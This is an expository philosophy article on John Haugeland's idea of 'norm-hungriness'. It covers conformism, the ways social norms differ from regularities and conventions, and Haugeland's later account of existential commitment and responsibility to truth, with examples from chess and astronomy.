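# Norm-hungriness: John Haugeland on why humans make and keep norms

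## What a norm is and what needs explaining

Norm-hungriness is the human readiness to create, adopt and follow norms, including norms with no evident use. A norm here is a standard by which conduct counts as right or wrong, rather than merely usual or unusual. The American philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010) used the term in 2002 for a trait that he thought was unique to humans and necessary for language to begin. Philosophers who agree that people have the trait disagree about what it depends on.

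Table manners are a simple example. In much of the West, the fork goes to the left of the plate. There is some rationale for this, since most people cut with their right hand, but hosts set the table the same way for left-handed guests, and a fork on the right wouldn't stop anyone from eating. Children learn the rule by watching others or being told by a parent. Many adults follow it even when setting the table only for themselves. People also correct one another. A parent moves a child's fork to the left, and a host quietly moves one that a guest put on the wrong side.

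Humans tend from an early age to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their local communities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). These norms range from rules against theft and promise-breaking to rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, holds that rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden characterize most of what people do.

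Perhaps the oddest thing about norms is that people keep them when nobody is watching. Colombo (2012), in *Complying with Norms*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, describes studies of people in the United States who smoke blunts, which are hollowed-out cigars filled with cannabis. In a group, each smoker takes a couple of puffs and passes the blunt on. Someone who won't pass it is called a "hedgehog", and someone who takes too many puffs may be ridiculed as a "steamer". Those who occasionally smoke alone also tend to take only a few puffs before putting the blunt out. This suggests that a group's rule can keep shaping conduct when the group isn't there to see. It does not establish that solitary smokers think a longer smoke would be wrong, since habit or thrift could produce the same behaviour.

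Correction is easier to observe. The psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues had confederates cut in between the third and fourth person in 129 queues at railway stations and other places in New York City. According to Colombo's account of the results, people physically ejected the intruder 10% of the time. When two intruders cut in directly in front of someone, 91% of people reacted with words, dirty looks or physical action. Only 5% reacted when two other people stood between them and a single intruder. People further back lose as much time as the person directly behind, so lost time cannot be the whole reason for objecting, and Colombo suggests that those nearest the intruder felt a special responsibility to object. The comparison is imperfect, because the number of intruders changed along with the distance. The confederates had no train to catch, yet they found even the idea of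 jumping the queue distressing, and some refused to do it.

### Four things that look alike

"Norm", "rule" and "ought" are loose words, and four different things pass under them.

A regularity is something that most people do. Most people brush their teeth, but on Colombo's view someone who doesn't breaks no social norm, because people in general have no shared expectations about it. Regularities do affect whether people keep norms. The social psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues put flyers under the windscreen wipers of parked cars, and varied both how littered the surroundings were and what the returning drivers saw a confederate do. Drivers threw the flyer on the ground most often when the place was already littered and they had just watched someone add to the mess. Almost none did so after watching someone pick litter up. But a driver who drops a flyer in a filthy car park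 is still littering, even if most people there do the same. The standard persists, at least for a while, even when most people ignore it.

Biological functions involve a different "ought". A doctor may say that a heart ought to pump blood, meaning that hearts are for pumping because it helped the ancestors of present animals to survive and reproduce. A heart that stops has failed, but it has not misbehaved, and nobody can hold it to account. Social norms need not aid survival or reproduction, and sometimes they work against them. The captain of the *Titanic* ordered that women and children go first. The ship took two hours and forty minutes to sink, and the women and children on board were more likely to survive than the men. The captain of the *Lusitania* gave the same order, but the ship sank in 18 minutes, and young men were more likely to survive than anyone else. Colombo, drawing on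 work by the economist Bruno Frey and colleagues, attributes the difference to time, arguing that only the slower sinking allowed the norm to override the instinct to survive. Two ships are a small sample, but men on the *Titanic* seem to have kept a rule at the risk of their lives.

An instrumental rule states what to do to get something, such as "salt the water if you want the pasta to have flavor." Someone who doesn't care about flavor can forget this rule, and ignoring it leads to bland pasta but wrongs nobody. Tipping in North American restaurants is hard to explain as a way to buy good service, because diners tip after the meal and typically don't expect to meet the same server again. No law requires a tip either, yet almost all diners leave one, apparently without much thought.

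This last boundary is the hardest to maintain. A diner who tips only to avoid the waiter's scorn is following an instrumental rule. Colombo gives such motives considerable weight, particularly the anticipation of shame, guilt and other people's contempt. But even if these motives explained every tip, there would still be a norm of tipping that was more than an instrumental rule, because the waiter's scorn makes sense only if the waiter thinks that leaving nothing is wrong.

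A social norm is a norm that exists because members of a community keep it and hold one another to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, norms typically show up as common patterns of behaviour that social sanctions keep in place. Unlike the workings of hearts or the boiling of water, social norms vary from one community to another. For example, a tip that an American waiter counts on would seem condescending to a waiter in Japan.

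Colombo gives the content of a social norm a simple logical form:

For every *x*, if *Px* then *Mx*.

Here *x* ranges over pieces of behaviour, *P* picks out a type of behaviour, and *M* ascribes a normative property such as being right or being wrong. In the fork example, the formula becomes "for every laying of a place, if it puts the fork on the right, it is wrong". This captures what the norm requires but not what makes it anybody's norm. Colombo warns against reading the formula as a sentence that people carry in their heads and apply without exception. Behaviour can be regular without an inner rule of that kind.

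The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account Colombo summarizes, explains social norms in terms of expectations. People prefer to comply with a social norm on condition that they expect others to comply and believe that others think they ought to. This account requires such complex beliefs that it might rule out toddlers and chimpanzees before any experiment is run. Detel (2008), in *On the Concept of Basic Social Norms*, tries to define a social norm with as little as possible, using affects and feelings together with regularities, standards and corrections of behaviour. On this definition, norms can exist without language. That is a considerable advantage when the dispute is about whether norms depend on language, because a definition that mentioned discussion or avowal would decide the question in advance.

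Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about whether moral norms differ in kind from conventional ones, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the question as unresolved. Norm-hungriness covers both, but the fork rule is a more revealing case than the rule against hitting people, because it can't be explained by sympathy for a victim.

The fork rule may have a use after all, since it lets diners know where to reach. Colombo similarly proposes that social norms reduce uncertainty about what other people will do, and that people punish deviation partly because it makes the social world harder to predict. This may well be right about why communities end up with norms, but it explains less about individuals. The fork's place would be equally predictable on either side of the plate, and a ten-year-old who has never thought about predictability can still be sure that the fork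 is in the wrong place.

### Haugeland and the problem of error

Haugeland came to norms from a question about minds. His central concern was what philosophers call intentionality, or how thoughts are about things. He earned a physics degree at Harvey Mudd College, served as a Peace Corps volunteer in Tonga, and wrote his doctorate at Berkeley, where Hubert Dreyfus, an interpreter of Martin Heidegger, was one of his mentors. He taught at the University of Pittsburgh from 1974 to 1999 and then at the University of Chicago until his death. He coined the widely known term "GOFAI", for "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", meaning programs that work by manipulating symbols.

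A thought can be about something and still get it wrong, as when someone believes that a shop is open when it is shut. Ordinary physical traces do not seem to work like that. A footprint has whatever shape the foot and the mud gave it, and if it misleads a tracker, the mistake is the tracker's. An account of the mind that begins from causes therefore has to explain how error is possible, and error seems to require a standard that a belief can fail to meet. A false theory in physics and a misplaced fork both fail to meet a standard, though neither breaks a law of nature. Haugeland looked for the source of such standards partly in communities, through what he called conformism, the joint tendency to act as others do and to press others to do the same. He also came to argue that objectivity depends on commitment, a theme of the essays in his *Having Thought* (1998).

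### Where the phrase comes from

The word "norm-hungriness" appears in an exchange between Haugeland and Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, in Hugh Clapin's edited volume *Philosophy of Mental Representation* (2002). In a comment on Clark's work, Haugeland wrote that the native "wetware" of our species, meaning the brain, had to evolve "so as to support our norm-susceptibility and norm-hungriness" (quoted in Colombo). Clark used Haugeland's term in the title of his reply, "The Roots of 'Norm-Hungriness'".

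The phrase "norm-hungry" resembles "representation-hungry", which Clark and Josefa Toribio used in 1994 to describe problems that a creature apparently could not solve without inner representations. The usual example is thinking about things that are absent. Haugeland was writing about Clark, so he may well have had the earlier phrase in mind, but this is a guess. He uses "hungry" differently, to describe a creature that looks for norms rather than a problem that calls for representations.

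It is unclear how literally to take the word "hunger". Colombo finds the notion vague and proposes to understand it as a need or desire to create and abide by many norms. This is Colombo's own reading, and it may be too strong, since a person can lay the fork on the left without wanting norms, just as a person can speak grammatically without wanting grammar. "Readiness" is a safer word because it describes what people do and leaves their motives open. Haugeland's pairing of "susceptibility" with "hungriness" at least suggests that he meant something more active than being easy to influence.

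Haugeland was more definite about the result, writing that norm-hungry creatures form communities whose structures can rely on nearly everyone's abiding by nearly all the norms nearly all of the time. Compliance with a particular norm can still fall away quickly, as it did in Cialdini's car parks. But the drivers who littered were mostly doing what others around them had done, so the norm failed through something close to the conformism that Haugeland described.

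### The question

Haugeland held that norm-hungriness came before language and depended on some change in the human brain distinct from whatever supports speech. Clark reversed the order, calling norm-hungriness a "secondary effect of getting language going". Colombo agrees with Haugeland about the order but names a different capacity, florid control, which is self-control exercised for goals that do not themselves serve survival, reproduction or bodily need. Haugeland left the change in the brain largely unspecified, so florid control is an addition to his view and should be judged separately.

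Both proposals could be right. Language might supply norms that only a creature with unusual self-control could keep, or each capacity might explain a different part of the trait, since inventing a rule about forks, following it alone in the kitchen and correcting a guest who breaks it are different achievements. Both proposals could also be wrong, and norm-hungriness might instead come from mental processes that let us learn and enforce norms but don't especially depend on language or florid control.

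## How conformism produces norms

Twenty years before he wrote of norm-hungriness, Haugeland explained in *Heidegger on Being a Person* (1982) how a community could come to have norms. He called the paper a "rather free-wheeling" interpretation of *Being and Time* (1927), the main work of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. It begins with two of Aristotle's descriptions of human beings, as animals that use words and as animals that take part in a community. Later philosophers tended to start from the first, as Hobbes did when he tried to explain life in a commonwealth by showing that it was rational. Haugeland read Heidegger as starting from the second, and as trying to ground speech, tools and self-criticism in community life. On this view the first norms cannot have depended on language, because language depends on norms.

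Haugeland returned to the mechanism in "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990), which arranges theories of intentionality like players on a baseball field. In both papers he was partly explaining a position he found in other philosophers, but the mechanism is his own reconstruction.

### Imitation and censure

Haugeland asked readers to imagine a community of versatile creatures and specified almost nothing about them except that they are conformists. Each might start with its own way of greeting or eating. Conformism combines imitativeness, the tendency to do as others do, with censoriousness, the tendency to make sure that one's neighbors do the same and to suppress variation. The creatures have both tendencies by nature. They must be able to respond differently to different things and to change one another's dispositions more or less permanently, as rewards and punishments do, but they don't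 need thought, reasoning or language.

"Censoriousness" sounds harsher than Haugeland intended. In his 1990 paper, quoted in Winning's doctoral thesis *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (2019), censorship includes both smiles that lead a creature to repeat what it did and electric shocks that discourage it from erring.

This pressure to conform makes people's dispositions cluster. Haugeland compared this to how herds form. Range animals tend to gather, so they form herds with gaps between them, but chance and other factors determine how many herds there are and where they graze. Similarly, conformism ensures that clusters of similar dispositions form, but doesn't determine what those dispositions are. For example, it could explain why nearly every household in a town lays the fork on the same side, but not why that side is the left.

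A small example with invented numbers shows how this might work. Ten people stand at different distances from others in conversation, ranging from 40 to 140 centimetres and averaging 90. In each round, everyone first imitates the others by moving a fifth of the way toward the average. Then they all frown at anyone still more than 10 centimetres from it, which makes that person close half of the remaining gap. In the first round, the person who began at 140 moves to 130 by imitation and then to 110 because of the frowns.

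| Stage | Distances in centimetres, rounded | People who drew frowns |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40, 50, 70, 80, 85, 95, 100, 110, 130, 140 | – |
| After round 1 | 70, 74, 82, 82, 86, 94, 98, 98, 106, 110 | 6 |
| After round 2 | 82, 84, 84, 84, 87, 93, 96, 96, 96, 98 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 84, 85, 85, 85, 87, 93, 95, 95, 95, 96 | 0 |

Imitation alone would also have drawn the ten together, but more slowly. After three rounds they would still have ranged from about 64 to 116 centimetres.

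Suppose a newcomer who likes to stand at 140 centimetres replaces the person who stands at 96. The average distance rises to about 94. In the next round the others frown only at the newcomer, and he moves in to about 113 centimetres, while nobody else shifts by much more than 2. If members were replaced one at a time, the habit might survive the departure of all ten, though the distance could drift. Haugeland made the same point about herds, which can outlast many generations of animals.

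The example is simpler than Haugeland's picture because everyone looks to a single average, so only one cluster can form. If people paid attention only to those who already stood much as they did, several clusters could survive, as several herds can share a range.

### Why the cluster is a norm

For Haugeland, the ten people's distance is a norm and not just a regularity because they also censure departures from it. Censure gives the cluster what he called a "de facto normative force", so stepping outside it is improper as well as unusual.

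Nobody frowned in round three, but the norm was still in force, because everyone remained ready to frown. Haugeland said that norms govern dispositions rather than particular acts. This makes a well-kept norm hard to see. Winning cites the social theorist Stephen Turner's remark that one can identify norms only by watching what happens when someone breaches them.

Haugeland also distinguished norms from conventions as the philosopher David Lewis defined them. A Lewis convention lasts because each person does better by following it, given that others do. Driving on the left in Britain is a standard example, and a driver would be foolish to ignore it. Conformists don't follow their norms out of self-interest. Those norms might benefit nobody, and Haugeland thought that conventions lose normative force to the extent that they rest on self-interest. This distinction seems too sharp as a way to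 sort actual practices, since British drivers also blame people who drive on the right. It is more plausible as a distinction between two explanations of why a practice lasts, and both may be true of the same practice.

Norms that most people break, such as a norm against littering in a filthy car park, are harder for Haugeland to explain. If a norm is the cluster of what people are disposed to do, then the norm there is to litter. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, avoid this problem by defining norms through approval and disapproval. On their definition, behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A norm against littering can then persist where most people litter, so long as most of them also scold those who do. Haugeland could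 accept this amendment with little change to his account, since he already distinguished the disposition to act from the disposition to censure. He would still have to explain how the two can diverge, because conformism normally keeps them together.

### From single norms to a way of life

A norm connects a kind of situation with a kind of conduct, so people who keep it must be able to recognize both kinds. Haugeland's example was a community that plays chess without written rules. One of its norms is that the king moves a single square in any direction, and another is that players must protect the king from attack. To keep and enforce these norms, the players must all identify the same piece as the king. That piece is a king only because of its place in the norms, so a bottle cap would serve just as well. Haugeland called such a place, defined by many norms together, a role.

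Tools have roles too. A hammer is for driving nails, nails are for fastening boards, and the norms of carpentry connect these roles. Someone who scratches graffiti into a subway wall with a screwdriver may do it cleverly and successfully, but is still misusing the screwdriver. Haugeland thought that an ape fetching bananas with a stick, by contrast, may succeed or fail but cannot misuse the stick, because the stick is not *for* anything.

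People also occupy roles, and the community holds them accountable for how they perform them. A sergeant who doesn't salute a captain is reprimanded, but a hammer with a loose head isn't. Haugeland imagined conformists that were each physically like a beehive, with the bees as organs. When a bee visits a forbidden flower, the other hives sting her sisters, which, because of the hive's physiology, tends to suppress whatever its bees were doing. For Haugeland, the hive misbehaved, because the hive is what gets punished and changes its behavior. Similarly, a parent who spanks a child for stealing punishes the child as a whole rather than the fingers that took the object.

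Heidegger called the whole body of a community's norms *das Man*, which Haugeland translated as "the anyone". It is how anyone in that community acts. Haugeland thought many things depended on it, including chemistry, stamp collecting, Christmas and Cincinnati. He thought language did too, and treated words as a special kind of equipment whose proper use is to indicate things.

A frown can teach someone to stand further back in conversation, but it is less clear that frowns could teach the rules of chess. Castling, for example, is forbidden if the king has moved earlier in the game, even if it has since returned to its square. Players without language would have to work out from many disapproving looks that a move was wrong because of something that happened twenty moves earlier. Haugeland's argument shows that norms in general needn't depend on language, but not that a body of norms as intricate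 as ours could have developed without it.

### What "hunger" adds

Haugeland did not use the term "norm-hungry" in the 1982 paper. A creature could be a conformist without being hungry for norms. The ten people in the example might settle on a distance of about 90 centimetres and never develop another norm. Conformism reduces existing variation, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to look for norms or make new ones.

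People seem both to look for existing norms and to make new ones. A new employee watches where her colleagues sit at lunch before anyone has rebuked her for taking the wrong chair. Children walking home decide that nobody may step on the cracks, and soon accuse one another of cheating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, enforcement ranges from a disapproving look to gossip, ostracism and violence. But wanting to uphold existing norms is different from wanting new ones.

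Conformism can also partly explain, without appealing to norm-hunger, why people keep norms when there is no threat, as the solitary smokers appeared to do. Censure changes dispositions more or less permanently, so a person can keep behaving well long after the scolding has stopped. Haugeland added that a creature disposed to censure others' failures can also censure its own. Once it has language, it can ask itself what it would do in some situation, disapprove of the answer and change its mind, without misbehaving first.

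Westra and Kelly (2024), in *Natural Born Jerks?*, tell a story of how censure from others might become a settled habit. Alice finds the arguments for veganism persuasive and senses that her friends look down on her for eating meat. She announces online that she is going vegan but keeps eating meat in private. A friend catches her eating a meat pizza and gives her a look of disgust. The next time she is tempted, Alice remembers the look and orders a vegan pizza. Eventually even the thought of meat repels her, and she never eats it again. Because Alice is fictional, her story is evidence only that the process is easy to imagine. Conformism also leaves out part of the story, since Alice found the arguments persuasive before anyone censured her.

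Conformism can therefore explain much of why people keep norms without being threatened, but it explains little of their appetite for new ones, which is the part of norm-hungriness that most needs a further explanation.

### Does censure already presuppose norms?

One might object that conformism assumes what it is meant to explain, because censuring people seems to involve treating what they did as wrong. If the ten people frown because they think standing too close is wrong, they had a norm before they started frowning.

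In reply, Haugeland defines censure by its effects. A frown is censure if it makes others act more alike, whatever the person frowning thinks. A creature that frowns at behaviour unlike its neighbours' has to detect a difference, but it doesn't have to judge that anything is wrong. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert offers a rival definition, in which a social norm is a group's rule that the members jointly accept by agreeing to conform to it. Detel objects that this presupposes rules, language and agreements, none of which Haugeland's creatures have at the start.

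The objection can return in a subtler form, because any two acts are alike in some ways and different in others. Two people may both stand 90 centimetres away while only one of them faces the window. If the creatures need a standard to tell whether these acts are the same before they can conform, conformism seems to depend on a norm after all. Winning answers that the creatures' own responses fix what counts as the same. They frown at people because of how far away they stand, and ignore whether they face the window. As long as they all sort behaviour alike, no outsider has to choose the standard for them. This agreement might be partly innate. It might also come from conformism itself, since others would soon frown at anyone who frowned at people for facing the window.

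A related worry is that taking part in a social practice seems to require beliefs about the practice, so if beliefs get their content from social practices, neither could come first. The Brains Blog's *Evolving Enactivism* suggests that creatures can be directed at things around them before they have any states with content, which would avoid this circularity. This fits Haugeland's assumption that his conformists can perceive and respond but not yet reason. It doesn't explain how creatures came to be conformists, and in 1982 Haugeland said only that they are built that way.

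These replies seem enough to answer the charge of circularity, but they leave conformism better at explaining how a community comes to have a standard than how a person comes to care about meeting it. The Heidegger scholar Steven Crowell contrasts a "quasi-mechanical conformism" with a commitment that responds to norms as norms. Someone who steps back only because frowns have trained her to do so is conforming in the quasi-mechanical way.

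The conformist account also leaves no room for a whole community to be wrong about its own norms. That is acceptable for where to put forks, since the correct side is just the one people uphold, but much less so for claims about the world, which can be false even if everybody makes them. Haugeland came to think so too. According to Toribio (2008) in *Normativity*, Haugeland argued in 1998 that neither biological nor social rules could provide a foundation for telling the truth, and in later work he looks for one in the standards that make a practice such as physics possible.

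### Herds, robots and cells

If conformism requires so little, many things might have norms. Herds are the easiest case to exclude, because cattle gather without censuring one another. Haugeland used herds only as an analogy for how dispositions cluster.

It is harder to deny that animals that punish have norms. A dominant animal that bites a subordinate for touching its food changes the subordinate's behavior, but it isn't pressing the subordinate to act as others do, and it may only be protecting its food. This would look more like a norm if bystanders held both animals to the arrangement, including the dominant one when it took too much. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, use a similarly undemanding notion, the "normative regularity", which is roughly a pattern of conformity that a community socially maintains. If some animals do press their neighbors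 to do things the group's way, they have norms by Haugeland's definition, and he was wrong about apes and sticks. That would refute the claim that only humans meet the definition, but it wouldn't refute the definition itself.

Winning goes much further. He imagines a factory where worker robots assemble parts while inspector robots roam, sending any worker that performs badly to be repaired or scrapped. He argues that the inspectors' responses set a standard for the workers, even if no robot can think. He finds the same arrangement in living cells. A protein has to fold into the right shape to work, and sensor proteins detect when too many have failed to fold. The cell may then produce more of the molecules that help with folding, or slow the production of new proteins. If the problem is severe enough, the cell destroys itself. Winning welcomes this result because he wants to explain what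 it means for part of an organism to malfunction.

Probably neither case meets Haugeland's own definition. In his communities, the people whom the group brings into line go on to censure others. Winning's workers never inspect anyone and nobody inspects his inspectors, a difference that Winning acknowledges. The standard also has a different source. A sensor protein reacts to unfolded proteins because of its structure, and would presumably do so even if most of the cell's proteins were unfolded. Among the ten people, by contrast, the standard comes from what the others do. If most of them had stood at 60 centimetres, they would have frowned at someone who stood at 90. The cell's standard seems to come from biological function, like the heart's, rather than from conformity.

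One could remove these differences by redesigning the factory so that every robot inspected every other, took its standard from what most of them did, and changed its behavior when the others objected. These robots would be conformists, and Haugeland could hardly exclude them for not being human, since his hives weren't either. But a factory with one such norm would still have nothing like carpentry or chess, and its robots would not tend to invent a rule about cracks in the floor.

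## From going along to being committed

Suppose that every inspection robot in a factory passes a cracked bolt as sound, and that the robots correct any robot that rejects it. By the standard that conformism gives them, passing the bolt is correct, even though the bolt is cracked. Haugeland came to think that conformism could not close this gap between what a community upholds and how things are. He argued the point at length in "Truth and Rule-Following", the last essay in *Having Thought*.

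The essay is about truth, but it returns to Haugeland's old question of how thoughts can be about things. In their 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland and Pagondiotis connect the two through the possibility of error.

### Why agreement isn't enough

According to Toribio, Haugeland began by separating factual rules, which describe what happens, from governing rules, which prescribe what ought to happen. She illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys, so the two lists end up identical. If the basket didn't match the detective's list, the mistake would be in the list and he could correct it, but if it didn't match the shopper's list, the mistake would usually be in the shopping. Telling the truth involves governing rules,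 because people who make statements ought to make true ones. Haugeland wanted to know what kind of governing rules these are.

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A statement is about a thing only if it can be wrong about that thing, and whether it is wrong must depend on the thing.
2. Speaking truly therefore means complying with a governing rule. Nobody can comply with every such rule by consulting another rule about meaning or truth, since that would start an endless regress. Some more basic kind of rule must be at work.
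3. Biological functions supply one basic kind. But the only failure they allow for is malfunction, and an animal in good working order can still get things wrong.
4. Social norms supply another. They settle what it is proper for a member of the community to say. But if everybody makes the same statement and corrects anyone who denies it, the statement is proper whatever the thing is like.
5. So neither kind of rule allows a healthy community in full agreement to be wrong about an object.
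6. Communities are sometimes wrong in just this way, so telling the truth must depend on a further kind of rule.

One might object to the fourth step that a village could have a norm of calling a mushroom edible only if it doesn't make people ill. The whole village could break that norm without knowing, because it depends on the mushroom's effects. But conformists can't get such a norm so easily, because their norms consist of what they are disposed to do and to censure. If the villagers are disposed to blame every illness on bad water, and to frown at anyone who suspects the mushroom, then nothing in their dispositions makes it wrong to call the mushroom edible. The mushroom's effects could count against what the villagers say only if some villager were ready to let them, however many neighbours frowned, and conformism gives nobody a reason to do that.

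### The bird and the butterfly

The third step is weaker. Haugeland supported it with an imaginary species of bird, in a passage that Toribio quotes. The birds eat insects, and they evolved where most yellow butterflies were poisonous and most others were not, so they have a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow butterflies. Haugeland saw no grounds for saying that a healthy bird that rejects a harmless yellow butterfly in good light has mistaken it for a poisonous one. The bird's response can't mean anything beyond what normally triggers it, which is a yellow butterfly, and that is what the bird rejected. He said the same of a bird that eats a rare poisonous orange butterfly.

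Toribio disagrees. On biological accounts such as the philosopher Ruth Millikan's, a signal's meaning comes from what had to be there for the signal to benefit the animal's ancestors, not from whatever triggers it. Avoiding yellow helped the bird's ancestors only because it kept them from eating poison. The signal therefore means poison, and it is false when the butterfly is harmless, even though every part of the bird is working. Toribio compares the bird to a person with healthy eyes who falls because an optical illusion makes them see ten steps outside the house when there are twelve.

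This reply seems right. If the poisonous butterflies died out, every bird in the species would go on refusing harmless food, and on Millikan's account they would all be wrong. So a whole population can be wrong about an object by a biological standard. This might not last forever, since after enough generations without poison the avoidance could lose its function or acquire another. But even a temporary case is enough to show that the fifth step, as it stands, is false.

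Toribio thinks biology doesn't supply errors for which someone is answerable. She calls the bird's error "mindless misrepresentation" and contrasts it with "cognitive error". Her example of a cognitive error involves Joe, a trained logician. He knows that London is larger than Paris, has just learned from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis, and asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. Other people can ask Joe for his reasons, and he can see for himself where his reasoning goes wrong. His statement would be false even if he never went near any of the three cities, so a practical failure isn't what makes it false. Joe should have done better, but it makes no sense to say that the bird should have.

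Courts make a similar distinction. Toribio describes the case of Ngok Keir, who heard noises outside his house in Sudan, threw his fish spear at what he thought was a marauding monkey, and killed a woman who was cutting sorghum. Monkeys did raid the fields there, and it was legal to spear them. The court found him not guilty. There was nothing wrong with Keir's mind, but the court could not hold his terrible mistake against him.

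Haugeland's argument still supports a narrower conclusion. Evolution can explain how an animal comes to be wrong about an object, but that doesn't explain how anyone becomes responsible for being wrong. Conformism makes people responsible, but only to their neighbours. Haugeland still needed an account of how people could hold themselves responsible to the object, and he looked for it in chess.

### Regulations, standards and skills

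Some rules of chess govern what the players do, such as taking turns and moving a bishop only diagonally. Haugeland called these rules constitutive regulations. If a player breaks one, the opponent objects and the player takes the move back. Social norms are enough to deal with such violations.

Other requirements apply to the things on the board. A piece has to stay where a player puts it, and it can't be on two squares at once. Haugeland called requirements like these constitutive standards, which things must meet for there to be a game at all. His earlier account explained why a bottle cap can serve as a king, but not why a snowflake can't. Even if all the players agreed to treat a snowflake as the king and scolded anyone who doubted it, the snowflake would still melt during the game.

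The players also need what *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* describes as two types of recognitional skill. What Haugeland called mundane skills let players recognize and handle things within the game, for example by picking out a knight, seeing that it threatens two pieces, and moving it. Constitutive skills let them tell whether what happens on the board accords with the standards.

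These have to be separate skills, because otherwise a player could never find that a move was illegal. She can recognize a bishop by its shape and see where it is standing, whether or not it could have got there legally, so the two skills can give conflicting results. If she recognized bishops only by how they moved, a bishop that moved illegally would not look like a bishop to her.

For example, bishops move diagonally, so each one stays on squares of one colour for the whole game. Suppose a player looks back at the board and sees her light-squared bishop on a dark square. No series of legal moves could have put it there. She has three options.

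She can recheck, since the piece may really be a pawn, or bad light may be making a light square look dark. If the bishop is where it seemed to be, she can fix whatever put it there. If her opponent's sleeve caught it, they put it back. If the table wobbles, they wedge something under the leg, and if they keep confusing the pieces, they learn to tell them apart or buy a better set. But if the pieces keep changing squares whatever the players do, the third option is to give up the game, because chess can't be played on that board.

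A player can't ignore an illegal bishop move and still be playing chess, even if her opponent agrees to ignore it too. Two people who let bishops move however they like might enjoy themselves, and might even invent a new game, but they wouldn't have shown that chess allows those moves. Haugeland found in such cases a standard that agreement alone can't satisfy.

Chess still differs greatly from physics because people invented it. To make the two more alike, Haugeland imagined a version of chess in which the pieces move by themselves and are so hard to make out that observers need instruments to tell a rook from a knight. There are no players left to regulate, but the observers still have skills for identifying pieces and standards for what the pieces can do, so a rook that seems to move diagonally is still a problem for them.

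Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss science in much the same terms. Scientists have an experimental practice, with trained people, equipment and procedures, and a body of laws compatible with only some of the results they might conceivably get, so there is always a chance that a result will conflict with the laws. Haugeland thought that the surviving results are so compelling because scientists take this risk, and that astrology lacks credibility because astrologers don't.

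### Existential commitment

The player at the wobbly table has the easier option of not caring. A scientist can likewise leave an awkward reading out of the notebook. Haugeland told Pagondiotis that someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflicts couldn't possibly be a scientist. Such a person lacks what "Truth and Rule-Following" calls existential commitment, the resolve to hold to a practice's standards and to give the practice up if they can't be met.

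The term "existential" comes from Heidegger and concerns how a person lives. Haugeland contrasted existential commitment with the obligations people have to one another. A promise, for example, creates a status in a community, and the person I make it to can hold me to it or let me off. An existential commitment is a stance that someone takes for herself, and nobody else can release her from it. Her opponent in chess can concede the game, but he can't permit her to regard a wandering bishop as part of it.

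The two halves of the definition are in tension. Someone who gave up chess the first time a piece moved unexpectedly would hardly be committed to it, but insisting forever that a hopeless board was in order would only be stubborn. Haugeland described the relevant skills as resilient, meaning that people persist with them when things go badly and adjust them to succeed. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* sketches an account of rule-following influenced by Haugeland and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. It also makes resilience a requirement of genuine rule-following, and it stresses that rules have a social dimension.

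Planetary astronomy illustrates both halves. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. After rechecking, they repaired the account by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Observers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846, and they would have missed it if astronomers had given up Newton's laws at the first sign of trouble. When Mercury also proved to be off course, by what later turned out to be about 43 arcseconds a century, astronomers tried the same repair and named the supposed planet Vulcan, but nobody ever confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, and physicists gave up Newton's theory as the exact truth.

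Haugeland argues that a commitment can constrain a person even if nobody else can enforce it and she can release herself from it. His argument is only partly convincing. A chess player is free to stop playing, but she can't accept a bishop in an illegal position and still be playing chess, so she doesn't control what follows from letting herself off. But commitment alone doesn't make anyone responsible to the facts, since an astrologer may be as devoted as any physicist. On Haugeland's account, the astrologer lacks a practice whose results could force him to give it up, so responsibility to the facts requires both commitment and that risk.

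Haugeland applied the same idea well beyond science. He thought the deepest essence of humanity was the ability to tell the difference between what someone tells us to do and what we ought to do, and that computers lacked this ability. Haugeland and Pagondiotis consider the reply that a person who refuses an order out of conscience is merely obeying a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls this reply "absurd, and even vile", and says that taking responsibility means standing up and deciding who one is.

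That is more a protest than an argument. He could have appealed to the regress in the second step of his argument about truth. If people could judge every rule only by a higher rule, they would never finish judging, so the chain has to end in something other than a rule. But it might end in a disposition from their upbringing, and then the person who refuses would be less like the committed chess player and more like a conformist whose training happened to conflict with the order.

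### Ordinary and authentic responsibility

Haugeland developed the connection between responsibility and thought in *Authentic intentionality* (2002). He started from computationalism, the theory that thinking is computation. Thinking presupposes intentionality, so if thinking is computation, computation presupposes it too, and someone has to explain where intentionality comes from.

Some intentionality is derivative: it comes from something else that already has it. A road map is about a city because people drew it and read it that way. But not all intentionality can be derivative, and Haugeland called the rest original. Philosophers had mostly assumed that only mental states could have original intentionality. He introduced the distinction so that they could state this assumption and ask whether it was defensible.

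He then claimed that human original intentionality requires responsibility, which comes in two grades. Ordinary responsibility is caring whether theory and observation agree, and working to resolve the conflict when they don't. It covers the rechecking and repairing that astronomers did for Uranus, and most research never requires more. Authentic responsibility means facing the possibility of having to give the whole thing up. Haugeland linked it to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a crisis, when long effort has failed to resolve the conflicts in a field, and to what Heidegger called anxiety.

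Haugeland told Pagondiotis that authentic responsibility is a prerequisite "at least sometimes and in some people", so not everyone who has a thought needs it. A three-year-old can believe that the cat is in the garden without ever having faced the collapse of a paradigm. But this has an odd consequence. If the child's thought is of the distinctively human kind, that is partly because other people, whom she may never meet, would be prepared to abandon their theories. The claim is easier to accept for physics, where the theories that everyone relies on owe their standing to people who were willing to drop them.

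### Do practices already answer to objects?

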